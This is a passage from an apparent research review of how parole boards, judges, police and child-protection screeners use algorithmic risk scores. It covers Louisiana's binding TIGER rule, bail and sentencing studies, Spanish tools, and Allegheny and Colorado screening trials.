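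Performance targets can also encourage staff to accept scores without checking them. A daily target for closed cases leaves less time for checking, and a target for agreement with the tool rewards acceptance directly. In one experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, participants did not follow the machine's advice more when they were paid for accurate predictions, but they did when they were paid to follow it. A manager who treats frequent overrides as a sign of poor work gives staff much the same incentive. On that measure, an official who carefully overrides 25% of recommendations looks worse than one who overrides 10% at random.

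Most of the evidence on these pressures comes from laboratory studies. The evidence from officials is mainly testimony. For example, Dutch probation workers told the inspectorate that they had less to justify when they used OxRec. Researchers could test the effect of these pressures more firmly by comparing decisions before and after an agency introduced an approval rule or a target.

### Louisiana's binding score

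A legislature can remove officials' choice by making the score binding. ProPublica and Verite News reported in 2025 that under a Louisiana law passed in 2024, prisoners can ask the parole board for early release only if a computerised tool rates them as low risk. Seven national experts told the reporters that no other state uses scores to rule out large numbers of prisoners automatically.

The tool is called TIGER, short for Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry. The state corrections department and researchers at Louisiana State University developed it with a $1.75 million federal grant. They designed it to identify prisoners at high risk of reoffending so that prisons could give them more counselling, therapy and job training. Officials began using the scores in parole decisions in 2018, as one factor among several.

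Even then, some but not all board members refused to parole anyone with a moderate or high score. Tony Marabella, a former judge who served on the board, said he gave more weight to a prisoner's disciplinary record and completed courses. Former members told ProPublica that they did not object to the tool as long as it remained one consideration among many.

Alonzo Allen's case shows what a hearing could add. In 2021 he had a moderate score, partly because authorities had twice revoked his parole. A board member asked him whether the instrument might be wrong, and the prison's warden described his work on his addictions. The board voted unanimously to release him. Nearly four years later he was working as a truck driver and had not violated his parole. The board had information that the tool lacked, though the outcome does not prove that the score was wrong, because many people at moderate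 risk never reoffend.

Calvin Alexander had the same score and a similar record, but his hearing was due after the law took effect. He was 70, nearly blind and in a wheelchair, and had completed anger management classes and learned a trade. Two months before the hearing, prison officials wrote to tell him he was no longer eligible. TIGER mostly uses facts from a prisoner's past, such as age at first arrest, work history and earlier parole violations. It includes nothing about rehabilitation in prison, so Alexander could do nothing to lower his score.

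About 13,000 people, nearly half of Louisiana's prisoners, had moderate or high ratings, although not all of them would otherwise have qualified for parole. Between 1 August and 13 December 2024, the board cancelled at least 70 hearings because of the scores. Parole releases fell from an average of 32 a month in 2023 to six a month after the law took effect. The score cannot account for all of that fall, because the legislature also began to require a unanimous board vote and, ProPublica later reported, three years without disciplinary offences instead of one.

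A binding rule eliminates overrides. In the first table, this would help a board that overrides scores at random and harm one that overrides them carefully. The strongest argument for Louisiana's rule would therefore be evidence that the old board's overrides had done more harm than good. State senator Patrick McMath, who wrote the rule, instead argued that unrealistic petitions were delaying more deserving ones. The number of cases the board heard had fallen by 40% between 2016 and 2023, which weakens his argument but does not refute it, since a board can hear fewer cases and still have a backlog.

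The board can also correct a score only when it is too low, because only prisoners with low scores get a hearing, where the board can still refuse release. Experts told ProPublica that a tool like TIGER may predict that 40 of 100 people will reoffend but be unable to identify which 40. A law that denies all 100 a hearing therefore denies one to the 60 who would not reoffend.

Louisiana's lawmakers may have made the score binding without trusting it. Governor Jeff Landry had campaigned against early release, and the legislature abolished parole for nearly everyone whose crime took place after 1 August 2024. Critics saw the eligibility rule as another way to end parole. The state also made exceptions when it had a different aim. ProPublica reported that the board did not have to require a low score at hearings on parole for deportation.

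The law may also face a constitutional challenge. Sonja Starr, a law professor at the University of Chicago, said that tying parole to a score that prisoners cannot improve appears to increase their punishment retroactively, which the US Constitution forbids.

Many prisoners whom the score bars from parole will leave prison early anyway, because Louisiana law shortens sentences for good behaviour. According to the Louisiana Department of Public Safety and Corrections' *2025 Annual Report* (2026), the parole board has begun to review information on these prisoners' risks and needs before their release. The board cannot change their release dates, but it can decide whether particular supervision conditions would help them. This task is closer to what the state developed TIGER to do.

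## What judges do with risk scores

Louisiana's binding rule is an exception. *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024) reports that the vast majority of places using these tools before trial offer the recommendation as advice and generally cannot make judges follow it. Studies of courts in several states have measured what judges do with that advice. Most found that scores changed some decisions, that judges often departed from them, and that the effect on crime or jail numbers was small or absent.

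### Kentucky's return to old habits

A 2011 Kentucky law that made judges consider a risk score before setting bail quickly changed their decisions. In the following months, the share of defendants released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points, and it rose more among those the tool rated as low or moderate risk. The Intercept (2020) reported these figures from Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), which used records of more than a million criminal cases.

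The number of people who left jail before trial rose much less. A likely reason is that many defendants would have paid their bail and gone home anyway. If judges stop demanding money from 13 more defendants in every 100, and 10 of those 13 could have paid, only three more people are released. The other 10 would have been released either way, though they benefit from not having to pay.

Even the change in bail practice faded, and more than half of it had disappeared by the beginning of 2016. Stevenson told The Intercept that judges "were going back to their prior ways." While they lasted, the extra releases led to more missed court dates and more crime before trial. Stevenson found no effect on racial disparities.

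In a comparison over time, other changes in the courts can look like an effect of the score. A jump in the months after a law takes effect is hard to explain any other way, but a slow decline over several years has more possible causes. Sino Esthappan, a sociologist who has interviewed judges about these tools, links the decline to fading support from the court bureaucracy. *Roadblock to Reform*, a 2018 brief from the American Constitution Society, blames politicised systems of selecting and retaining judges. Both explanations are plausible, since a judge who must face voters has reason to worry about a release that goes wrong, and will worry more once nobody in the court administration is pressing for releases.

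### The same score with a new recommendation

Kentucky also provides the best evidence that a tool's recommendation can influence judges separately from its score. Alex Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied bail decisions there between 2011 and 2013. The predictions that judges received stayed the same during this period, but the recommendations that accompanied them changed. Because only some cases came with explicit advice to be lenient, Albright could separate the effect of the advice from the effect of the prediction.

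Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* found that a lenient recommendation increased lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40% in borderline cases. A study of all defendants could easily miss this large effect. If 20 of every 100 cases are borderline and judges would have been lenient in 10 of those without the recommendation, it adds three or four lenient decisions, a change of three or four percentage points across the whole caseload.

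Albright suggests that the advice reduced judges' liability for mistakes. This would be a field example of the fear of blame discussed earlier. That fear can make officials follow a score they doubt, but here the advice seems to have freed some judges to be as lenient as they already wished to be.

Her results are consistent with that explanation but do not prove it. A judge who does not know how often defendants rated "moderate risk" are arrested might also welcome a recommendation. In that case the recommendation would make up for the judge's lack of knowledge, and it would have the same effect on a judge who did not fear blame.

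### Virginia's tick box

Virginia adopted its sentencing worksheet for drug and property offences to save prison beds. The state had abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent crime, so it set a goal of diverting 25% of nonviolent offenders from jail or prison. Its sentencing commission therefore set the threshold to select the 25% of defendants with the lowest risk. Their cover sheets have a tick beside the words "Recommended for Alternative Punishment". The score itself is on a later page, given in points with no probability attached. Judges can ignore the tick without writing reasons, because an ordinary sentence still complies with the state's guidelines.

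Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, measured the effect of the recommendation by comparing defendants who scored just below the threshold with those who scored just above it. These defendants differ by a point or so and should be alike in most other ways, so a sudden difference between their sentences is probably due to the recommendation. Defendants just below the threshold were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

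Fewer than half of the defendants recommended for diversion received it. That share overstates the tool's influence, because judges would have diverted some of these people without the worksheet. Among defendants who scored near the threshold, the recommendation changed whether they received custody or an alternative in about six cases in 100.

Stevenson and Doleac estimated the overall effect by comparing how sentences changed after 2002 for defendants who were eligible for the worksheet and for those who were not. The total use of custody for eligible defendants stayed the same, because shorter sentences for those with low scores offset longer sentences for those with high scores. The legislature had wanted the worksheet to encourage leniency, but some judges apparently also treated a missing tick as a sign of high risk.

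The researchers found no robust decline in new felony convictions within three years of sentencing. There should have been a decline if the scores had helped judges imprison more of the people who would otherwise have reoffended, because the same amount of custody would then have prevented more crime. Judges also appeared to use the scores less over time. The published version of the paper (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) likewise reports no detectable gain in public safety and no detectable fall in incarceration.

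Virginia's legislature appoints the state's judges and decides every eight years whether to reappoint them. That process is also political, but since these judges don't face voters, popular elections can't be the whole reason judges lose interest in these tools.

### Leniency towards the young

Part of the explanation in Virginia is that judges wanted to be lenient with young defendants, which the tool was not designed to do. Stevenson and Doleac found that judges often diverted young defendants despite scores that weighed against it, in keeping with the courts' tradition of leniency toward youth. They then simulated how defendants under 23 would have fared, compared with older ones, if judges had followed every recommendation.

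| Change for young defendants relative to older ones | As judges used the tool | If judges had always followed it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of jail or prison | 4 percentage points higher | 15 percentage points higher |
| Length of sentence | 12% longer | 53% longer |

The tool therefore made sentencing harsher for the young, though judges prevented most of the increase it recommended. A researcher who counted only prediction errors would record many of these lenient decisions as mistakes. But the judges may have known that a 20-year-old was likely to reoffend and still thought prison was the wrong punishment. Stevenson and Doleac argue that earlier studies may have overestimated judges' errors for this reason, and they expect the same reluctance to jail young people in bail hearings, where risk is supposed to be the only consideration. If so, some of the apparent mistakes of New York's bail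 judges were deliberate leniency toward young defendants.

The researchers also considered whether prison makes high-risk people more likely to offend afterwards, which could have cancelled the benefit of imprisoning them. Instead, they found that incarceration reduced reoffending for up to seven years after sentencing. A simpler possibility is that the scores added little information. Even under ideal conditions, predictions explained less than 3% of the variation in who reoffended. Both Virginia's score and one the researchers built could still sort many defendants by risk, but it is unclear how much of this the judges already knew.

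Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the worksheet widened the sentencing gap between Black and white defendants across Virginia, although they could not rule out a moderate increase in sentences for Black defendants. The gap did grow in the courts that responded most to the scores, where Black defendants had higher scores on average and judges were more willing to overlook a high score when the defendant was white. Lay volunteers had shown a similar pattern in laboratory experiments, and the Virginia finding suggests that judicial experience does not remove it.

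Virginia's separate tool for sexual offenders could only authorise longer sentences, by raising the upper limit in the guidelines by 50%, 100% or 300%. People who scored just above a threshold received sentences 34% longer than those just below it. Yet sentences for rape fell overall after the tool was introduced, because judges became more lenient with people who had low scores. Many judges told the researchers in interviews that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for the judge than detaining someone who would not have. A low score may have protected them from political criticism for being lenient, much as Albright suggests for Kentucky. There were few such cases, and the researchers offer this only as a hypothesis.

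Prosecutors also influence sentences in Virginia. About 88% of felony convictions there came from guilty pleas, and prosecutors, who can see the worksheet during negotiations, often agree on a sentence with the defence before the judge approves it. Officials completed the worksheet for only about 70% of the people who seemed eligible. In some cases where a judge appears to have ignored the tool, a prosecutor may have ignored it or nobody may have filled in the worksheet.

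### The trial in Dane County

A randomised trial avoids many of the problems with comparing different years or defendants. The first randomised trial of judges' use of a risk tool tested the PSA in Dane County, Wisconsin, and covered 1,891 cases. Judges saw the PSA's scores and recommendation in only some of the cases. In all of them, they chose between release on a signature, a small cash bond and a large one.

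According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, judges who saw the recommendation followed it 70% of the time. Their decisions were neither more nor less accurate than those of judges who had not seen it. The two groups did not differ significantly in how often they were too lenient with people who went on to offend or too strict with people who did not, and the result was the same for men and women and across racial groups.

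Judges who never saw the PSA must often have made the choice it would have recommended, so the 70% agreement rate shows the tool's influence only when compared with their rate. If they made that choice in 68% of cases, the PSA brought only two more decisions in every 100 into line with its advice. If they did so in 50%, it brought 20 more.

The trial is good evidence against a large effect but weaker evidence against a small one. About 30% of defendants experienced the main outcomes, and if the two groups were equal in size, chance could easily produce a difference of up to four percentage points. A tool that prevented two rearrests per 100 defendants would be worth having, but this trial would probably not have detected an effect that small.

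More deference would not necessarily have helped either, since following every PSA recommendation would have led to more errors than the judges made alone. When judges departed from the recommendations, as they did in 30% of cases, they may have been rejecting some false alarms.

### Judges whose overrides help

In another American city, most judges would have done better to follow the tool's recommendations. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) estimated how accurate judges were when they overrode an algorithm's advice on bail. The data begin in October 2016, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*. Courts there assigned cases to judges at random, so the researchers could compare judges much as the New York study did.

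When they used their discretion, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most were no better than chance at choosing which recommendations to override. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

These better judges used relevant facts in the case reports that the algorithm lacked. Angelova and colleagues also found that these judges were less likely to overreact to dramatic events. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (Esthappan, 2024) describes one such event, in which someone released by a local court was arrested for a violent crime. Afterwards, judges were more likely to depart from the scores by being harsher, although the arrest was not evidence about the unrelated defendants they saw next.

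The study included 62 judges, so 10% is about six people. Six judges are enough to refute the idea that overrides are always harmful, but too few to establish with confidence what makes a judge good at them. The researchers call their evidence on this suggestive.

The Wisconsin and city results need not conflict. In Wisconsin the tool's advice was worse than the judges' own decisions, while in the city it was better than most of the judges' overrides. Courts use different tools on different defendants, and judges who know little about a tool's accuracy can't tell which situation they are in.

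### Poor and affluent defendants

The same risk information made judges more likely to imprison a relatively poor defendant and less likely to imprison a relatively affluent one in an experiment reported in *Impact of Risk Assessment on Judges' Fairness in Sentencing Relatively Poor Defendants* (Skeem, Scurich and Monahan, 2020). The 340 judges sentenced a man in a hypothetical drug case. Some read that he was relatively poor and others that he was relatively affluent, and only some of them received information about his risk.

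One possible explanation is that judges had seen poverty as an excuse for the crime until the score led them to see it as a sign of danger. The case was hypothetical, so the size of the effect in real courts is unknown. But if a score makes judges harsher to one group and more lenient to another, the two effects can cancel out in the average, and a researcher who reports only the average may conclude that judges ignored the score.

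### Why judges use a score or leave it out

Between July 2022 and July 2023, Esthappan interviewed 27 of the 61 judges (44%) hearing pretrial cases in four large criminal courts in urban American counties. That is a high share for a group that rarely agrees to interviews. He also watched 50 hours of hearings in one of the courts. Hearings commonly lasted about five minutes, and one judge said he or she received the reports only as the case was being called.

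Most of these judges knew that the scores contained errors, but many relied on them anyway when they were short of time or information. One judge, whom Esthappan calls Brown, normally wants to know why a defendant has a high score before deciding whether he agrees with it. When he has rushed into court without preparing, he reads only the score and skips the rest of the file. His account matches the prediction from laboratory research that people check automated advice less when they are busy. Judges may therefore rely on scores most in the cases where they are least able to notice a mistake.

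When they had more time, the judges used the scores selectively. One found only very high or very low scores helpful, because she learned nothing unexpected from those in the middle. Another routinely dismissed high scores for people like a 62-year-old found with a tenth of a gram of crack cocaine, whose score reflected a long criminal record. The same judge detained a man with a low score because he had carried a gun with an extended magazine, a fact the tool did not count.

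Both of that judge's departures from the score rest on facts the score handles badly, or seems to, and each is easy to defend. In both, the judge also fell back on the seriousness of the current charge, the habit that led New York's bail judges into error. Esthappan notes that many judges used their moral views of particular charges to decide when a score deserved attention. The scores were meant to replace that kind of assessment, but these judges used them only when their views of the charge allowed it.

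Judges also said they feared the political consequences of releasing someone who would then hurt somebody and appear in the news, and they saw no similar penalty for detaining a harmless person. At the start of hearings, they announced that a "statistically validated risk assessment" guided their decisions. When they intended to depart from the score, they said they were doing so "despite" it and gave a brief moral comment on the case. One judge admitted citing the score to justify a release that a victim opposed.

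Esthappan concludes that judges invoked scores selectively to make punitive decisions appear legitimate. The interviews are stronger evidence that judges used scores selectively than that they did so to justify punishment. The judge who cited a score against a victim's wishes was defending a lenient decision, and judges in Kentucky and Virginia may also have used scores to defend leniency. Interviews also can't establish how often judges use scores in these ways, and judges explaining their decisions may give better reasons than they had at the time.

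In a national survey that Esthappan cites, DeMichele and colleagues (2019) found that 63% of judges always or often agreed with the scores, while 79% always or often made decisions consistent with the recommendations. If the same judges answered both questions, at least 16% regularly made decisions consistent with a tool they did not regularly agree with. Some may have reached the same decisions for other reasons, but the gap is also consistent with judges sometimes following scores they doubt.

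Other judges hardly use the scores at all. In one southern county, judges saw them as a way to monitor their decisions and take away their professional skill, and effectively ignored them. For *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), Dasha Pruss interviewed judges and court staff in Pennsylvania, which had recently introduced a risk tool for sentencing, and found that judges overwhelmingly ignored it. Pruss attributes this to local customs about presentence reports, the way information about the tool reached judges, and changes the sentencing commission made to the tool in response to years of opposition. She argues that personal distrust of algorithms doesn't explain it.

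Her account suggests two ways to read a low rate of use. Judges may have considered the scores and rejected them, which is the scrutiny that agencies promise, or they may never have received the scores or learned what they were for. The sentence may be the same in either case, and court records seldom show which happened.

### The evidence on over-reliance

In a 2026 review that draws on much of this research, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have had at most modest effects on decisions before trial and at sentencing, and that the available evidence does not suggest that judges over-rely on them. They base the second conclusion mainly on the frequency of overrides in several courts and on the decline in Virginia, where an increase would be expected if judges were coming to defer to the tools more. Kentucky's decline, which they do not discuss, also supports this conclusion.

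This shows that judges do not simply follow the scores, but it does not establish that they scrutinise the ones they accept. In Dane County, judges departed from the PSA in 30% of cases, and that figure does not measure how carefully they considered the other 70%. A judge can override scores freely when a charge looks serious and accept them without reading the file on a busy morning, as the judge called Brown described.

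The review's first conclusion also depends on what counts as modest. The review cites a 2019 analysis by Viljoen and colleagues that combined 22 studies and found what the review calls small reductions in incarceration and reoffending. For incarceration, the odds ratio was 0.63, meaning the odds of being locked up were 37% lower with a risk tool. If 40% of defendants would otherwise have been detained, the tool would lower that to about 30%, which is more than a small reduction. The quality of the studies is a better reason for caution, because more than half had a serious risk of bias and Viljoen and colleagues rated the strength of the evidence as low.

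Albright's result is harder to fit with the review, which does not cite it. A recommendation that increases lenient decisions by 30 to 40% in borderline cases strongly affects those defendants, even if it barely changes the average across all cases. The extra leniency may have been justified, so the result does not prove over-reliance. But a mistaken score is most likely to decide the outcome in borderline cases, so a small average effect should not reassure defendants in those cases.

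Dyevre and Shahvaroughi acknowledge that the strongest studies cover only a few tools in a few places, nearly all of them American. They searched for work they judged relevant instead of searching exhaustively, and looked mainly at publications in English from 2010 to 2025. They expect further research to refine and perhaps revise their conclusions. They also call for longer studies of how overrides change over time, since the evidence of declining use comes from so few courts.

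A trial can also change the behaviour it measures. Judges who know researchers will compare their decisions may read files more carefully than usual, which would make over-reliance look rarer than it is. If a trial randomises cases instead of judges, each judge decides some cases with the score and others without it. A judge who learns from the scores that missed court dates matter more than the current charge may apply that lesson to every case. Decisions in the two groups would then look alike, and the researchers would report no effect even though the tool had changed the judge's thinking.

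Neither possibility is a reason to dismiss the Wisconsin result, because nobody has shown that either occurred there. Judges' use of scores in Kentucky and Virginia also faded in ordinary courts, with no trial under way. Researchers could reduce the second problem by randomising whole courts, so that some judges never see a score. They would need many more courts, because judges differ so much from one another.

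### Two Spanish tools

Officials in Spain reportedly depart from risk scores much less often than American judges do. Prison staff in Catalonia use a tool, RisCanvi, to assess prisoners' risk of reoffending, among other things, and the results inform decisions about leave and parole. According to press reports from 2021, staff changed its result about 3% of the time. Police use another tool, VioGén, when a woman reports violence by a partner or former partner. It estimates the risk of another attack and helps determine how much protection she receives. An external audit that the Eticas Foundation published in 2022 reported that officers kept the automatic rating in about 95% of cases.

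These rates suggest that the American findings may not apply everywhere, but they describe decisions made by prison staff and police officers. Judges are in a different position because they hear arguments from two sides and have a tradition of independence to defend. The 3% figure doesn't measure how often judges follow the RisCanvi ratings they later receive.

A low rate of departures can also have causes other than blind trust. VioGén lets officers raise a rating but not lower it, so an officer who thinks a rating is too high cannot depart from it. In both systems, staff supply some of the answers the software uses to calculate the result. An official who expects a high rating can choose answers that produce one, and the records will then show agreement. Esthappan cites research in which court officers adjusted their entries in this way to get the result they thought was right.

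The rates at which officials change ratings limit how many errors they can be correcting openly. If a tool puts 250 of every 1,000 people in the wrong category and officials change 50 ratings, at least 200 errors remain, even if every change is an improvement. At a rate of 3%, officials could correct at most 30. Only a very accurate tool would make so few errors, and the AUCs of criminal risk tools give no reason to expect such accuracy.

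To find out whether VioGén's officers miss dangerous cases, researchers would need to follow women whose low ratings officers left unchanged, count how many were attacked again, and then check whether the officers had information at the time that should have led them to raise the rating. Women whose ratings officers did raise are a poor comparison, because the extra protection may have prevented attacks that would have shown the higher ratings were justified.

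## What child protection workers do with risk scores

A software fault in Allegheny County gave call screeners the wrong risk score for some families. This let researchers study whether officials notice wrong scores in real cases, which no agency would agree to test deliberately. The researchers later compared the screeners' decisions with the correct scores. Researchers in other American counties have since recorded workers discussing scores and tracked what happened to the children.

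### Screening a call

A case usually begins with a phone call, often from a teacher, doctor or police officer who is legally required to report suspected abuse. A call screener writes down the allegation, looks up the family in the county's databases and decides whether to send an investigator ("screening in") or close the report without an investigation ("screening out"). If the report is screened out, the family may never learn that anyone called. An unnecessary investigation can frighten and stigmatise a family, while closing a report by mistake can leave a child in danger.

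The first version of the AFST, which the county launched in August 2016, used two formulas to estimate how likely each child was to be removed from home and to be reported again. The software converted each estimate to a score from 1 to 20 and displayed only the highest. If one child scored 15 for a new report and 17 for removal, and a sibling scored 6 for both, the screener saw 17. A removal score of 18 or more flagged the report for investigation, and the screener then needed a supervisor's approval to close it.

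The county intended the score to help mainly when a call left the danger unclear. Some allegations, such as sexual abuse, require an investigation regardless of the score.

### When the tool displayed wrong scores

Some time after the launch, the county discovered that the software's live database queries were wrongly returning zero for some facts. The tool could therefore score a family with several earlier reports as if it had none. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the displayed scores with the scores the tool should have shown. Most were equal or close, but some were far apart.

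The same researchers' first analysis, published in 2020, covered 11,802 reports that screeners were free to investigate or not. Screeners investigated about 45% of these reports both before and after the launch, probably because the county's resources limited the total, but they chose different ones after it. Among families whose correct score called for a flag, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

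The screeners had changed their decisions, but they did not simply follow the number on the screen.

| What the screener saw | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| A flag for investigation (all cases) | 66% |
| A flag that appeared by mistake | 57% |
| A score of 11 to 15 that was too low | Almost 60% |
| A score of 11 to 15 that was correct or too high | About 30% |

Families who should have been flagged were about equally likely to be investigated whatever score screeners saw, even when it was more than 12 points too low. If screeners had followed the scores blindly, they would have investigated the same share of cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15 whether or not that score was correct.

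Screeners could do this without understanding the formula because they had heard the caller's allegation, which the tool did not use at the time, and could open the family's records themselves. A screener who had just read about three earlier investigations would have had reason to doubt a score of 4. Dutch probation workers had no such clue that OxRec's formulas had been swapped.

The screeners may not have noticed any mistakes, however. The correct score summarises a family's records, so people who judge a case from those records will tend to agree with the correct score more than with a faulty one, even if they never look at the score. The changes after the launch show that at least some screeners paid attention to it, but some may have made up their minds first. The study is therefore stronger evidence that reading the file independently limits the damage from a wrong score than it is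 evidence that screeners can recognise a wrong score.

Screeners also corrected for scores that were too low more reliably than for scores that were too high. When the tool overstated the risk, they clearly adjusted for it only at the top of the scale. Even there, Fogliato and colleagues found a slight automation bias when closing the report required a supervisor's approval. Of the families wrongly flagged, 57% were investigated. Some of them would probably have avoided a visit without the flag, although families just below the threshold are also riskier than average.

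The paper cites a similar imbalance among judges in Maryland, who sometimes received sentencing recommendations that contained human errors. For violent offences, the judges became more lenient when a recommendation was mistakenly low but tended to discount one that was mistakenly high. Their corrections therefore tended towards leniency, while those made by officials in Allegheny County tended towards investigation.

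The correct score is only a forecast, so a decision that agrees with it may still be wrong. The results of investigations provide some further evidence. Before the launch, the county opened a case for 18% of the families it investigated and took no further action on 63%. Afterwards the figures were 21% and 56%, and most of the remaining families already had an open case. This suggests that screeners got slightly better at choosing which families to investigate, but the county decides when to open a case, and other things may also have changed.

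### Race and experience

Allegheny's screeners reduced the racial gap that the tool alone would have produced. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues analysed four years of the county's decisions and reported in 2022 that the algorithm alone would have created a 20% gap between the screen-in rates of Black and white children. With workers making the decisions, the gap was 9%. Workers told the researchers that they considered the whole situation and adjusted for what they saw as the tool's limitations.

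Fogliato and colleagues likewise found much smaller racial and socioeconomic gaps than the algorithm alone would have produced, but the gaps had not changed significantly from before the launch. Workers can therefore reduce the disparities the tool would produce without the county becoming more equal than it was before. A study by Rittenhouse and colleagues, which Grimon and Mills cite, found instead that disparities fell after the tool arrived. Rhema Vaithianathan, who co-wrote the study, helped to develop the AFST.

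A smaller gap is fairer only if workers are closing the right reports. The gap would also shrink if they closed reports on Black children who were in danger. Telling these cases apart requires information about what happened to the children, in addition to screen-in rates.

Lingwei Cheng and Alexandra Chouldechova found that senior screeners in Allegheny County were far more likely than less experienced colleagues to send a report for investigation, even when the score was the same. The less experienced screeners' decisions followed the scores more closely than those of senior screeners who had screened calls before the tool existed.

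This matters for the study of wrong scores, which covered only the first 17 months after the launch, when many screeners had presumably learned to judge reports without a score. As they leave, the county will depend more on screeners who have always had one, and nobody has tested whether these newer workers would cope as well with a similar fault. But the newer workers may simply have been less confident, in which case they would rely on the score less with experience.

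### Inside the meetings in Douglas County

*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) uses meeting transcripts to study what workers think when they see a score, which decision records do not show. At these meetings, teams in Douglas County, Colorado, decided which reports to investigate. The county recorded 52 meetings, and the 41 usable recordings cover 207 reports. As part of a larger randomised trial, some teams could see a risk score and others could not.

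The tool, the Douglas County Decision Aide, resembles the AFST. It uses 460 predictors to estimate a child's risk of removal from home within two years and converts the result to a score from 1 to 20. Its developers trained it on records from the Denver area, excluding Douglas County. Children who scored below 9 had less than a 5% chance of removal. Those who scored 20 had a 35% chance, so about two thirds of them would stay at home.

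Every caseworker on the teams had three hours of compulsory training. It explained that the score was based on past records of child welfare reports and public benefits, not the current report, and that it did not require any particular decision. The training did not cover the technical details. Someone in the room could usually explain what a score meant, but some caseworkers said they did not know which records it was based on, and some admitted they had not read the training materials.

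A team first looked up the family's history, then read the report, then discussed what to do. The team opened the risk score only after reaching an initial view and was supposed to consider the score in its final decision. Each case took about 12 minutes on average, including three to look up the history, four and a half to read the report and almost three to discuss it.

When the score matched the team's view, the caseworkers noted the agreement and moved on. One said a low score "sounds about right". The researchers found no case of anyone questioning a score that agreed with the team.

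Caseworkers dismissed scores in the middle of the scale. One called a 12 "a very neutral number", and another described middling scores as useless. The screen also displayed the percentage of children removed at each score, but the teams discussed only the number from 1 to 20. A team that was unsure about one family found a score of 8 no help. Yet an 8 meant that the chance of removal was below 5%, which is fairly clear information about removal, though not about whether an allegation deserves a visit. The caseworkers seem to have read a middle score as an even chance, although it meant that the case ranked near the middle.

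Caseworkers discussed scores longest when they disagreed with them, but they mostly talked about what was wrong with the score. They argued that the tool relied too much on the past, gave some facts too much weight or lacked information that they had. One team closed a report with a score of 19 because the parents' problems were in the past and the agency had already investigated them. Another team discounted a score because it probably reflected allegations against a biological parent the child did not stay with overnight.

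Some of these arguments were sound, because the tool left out the current report and so could not count a new injury or a parent's recent relapse. Others were mistaken. One caseworker explained a low score by saying that the only history was a single drunk driving charge, but the tool did not use parents' criminal records, a fact that most of the discussions overlooked. Caseworkers could therefore explain a score convincingly with reasons unrelated to how the software had calculated it.

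Teams sometimes made a game of guessing the score before opening it. In one exchange, a caseworker guessed 8, learned it was 15, asked about the family's history and decided to "stick with 8".

A high score changed the decision in only two cases. One report alleged physical abuse but lacked important details, and the team had decided to close it. After seeing a score of 16, a caseworker urged colleagues to reconsider, because nobody could rule out that the child's cuts came from abuse. The other report alleged sexual abuse of a child who already had an open case. The team had planned to close the new report, but after seeing a score of 20, it alerted the colleagues handling the open case and proposed a joint investigation.

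Eiermann and colleagues also tested whether teams were more likely to investigate reports with higher scores and found no significant association (coefficient = −0.02, p = 0.72). This fits the transcripts, but the estimate is imprecise. The odds of an investigation at a score of 20 could be from about a sixth to three times the odds at a score of 1. With so few reports, the test could easily have missed a moderate association.

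### Neither blind trust nor informed scrutiny

The Douglas County caseworkers usually kept their decision when the score disagreed with it, so they did not trust the tool blindly. But they looked for faults only in scores they disliked and stopped once they had an explanation that let them keep their decision, so their checks would not reveal which scores were wrong.

Suppose a team without a score makes the wrong choice on 20 of 100 reports. A score indicates the wrong choice on 30, including 10 of the reports that the team gets wrong. The team's choice matches the score's on 70 reports, and both are wrong on 10 of those. On the other 30, the team is wrong 10 times and the score 20 times.

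A team that always keeps its own decision makes 20 mistakes, as many as it would without the score. This is a reasonable default, because the team is right in two thirds of the disagreements. But it could halve its mistakes by working out which 10 disagreements it got wrong, and it will not try if it assumes that the tool is wrong every time they disagree. The 10 mistakes it shares with the score are even harder to find, because the team stops discussing a case once the score agrees with its decision.

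This behaviour resembles selective adherence, since caseworkers accepted the scores that matched what they already thought. But the transcripts contain no sign that they resisted the tool in principle. They consulted it as instructed and did not treat it as a threat to their authority.

The study covers one county in the first months of a new tool, and the caseworkers knew that researchers were recording them. Douglas County has since updated the tool. The larger trial found a slightly different pattern, in which teams that could see scores were somewhat more likely to investigate high-risk reports but no more likely to close low-risk ones. An effect that small could easily go unnoticed in 207 reports.

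### A trial that measured injuries

The best evidence on whether scores help children comes from a randomised trial that Grimon and Mills ran in another Colorado county. It covered 4,681 children from November 2020 to March 2022. Teams of about five people could see a score for some households and not for others, and a household stayed in the same group if someone reported it again. The teams didn't have to use the score, but they mentioned it in their notes in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

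The researchers linked the children to hospital records from across the state, which the developers had not used to build the tool. The group without scores had about 17 hospital visits for injury per 100 children. The group with scores had 21% fewer, or about 13 per 100. If the tool had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 7% of the time (p = 0.068).

The researchers combined six kinds of hospital visit, including visits for injuries, into an index of harm. The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower in the group with scores (p = 0.046). Children whom the county removed from home during the trial had an index 0.46 standard deviations higher than other children, so the difference between the trial groups was about 11% as large.

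Teams achieved this without carrying out more investigations or investigating more of the children with high scores. They seem to have chosen better in other ways. When a team had seen a score, the children whose reports it closed later suffered less harm. Investigators, who normally did not know the score, found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the team had seen a score, compared with 6% when it had not.

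Recent investigations may partly explain that result. The county had investigated 30% of the highest-scoring children within the previous year, so investigating them again might have added little. A high score also cannot justify an investigation if the new allegation does not amount to abuse or neglect under state law.

Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved teams the work of piecing together a family's history and let them give more attention to the current allegation. When a score was available, teams' notes more often mentioned siblings, custody and recent changes in the family. The benefits were also concentrated in difficult cases, such as those where teams expressed uncertainty in their notes. This explanation is plausible, though the notes are only a rough record of what a team considered.

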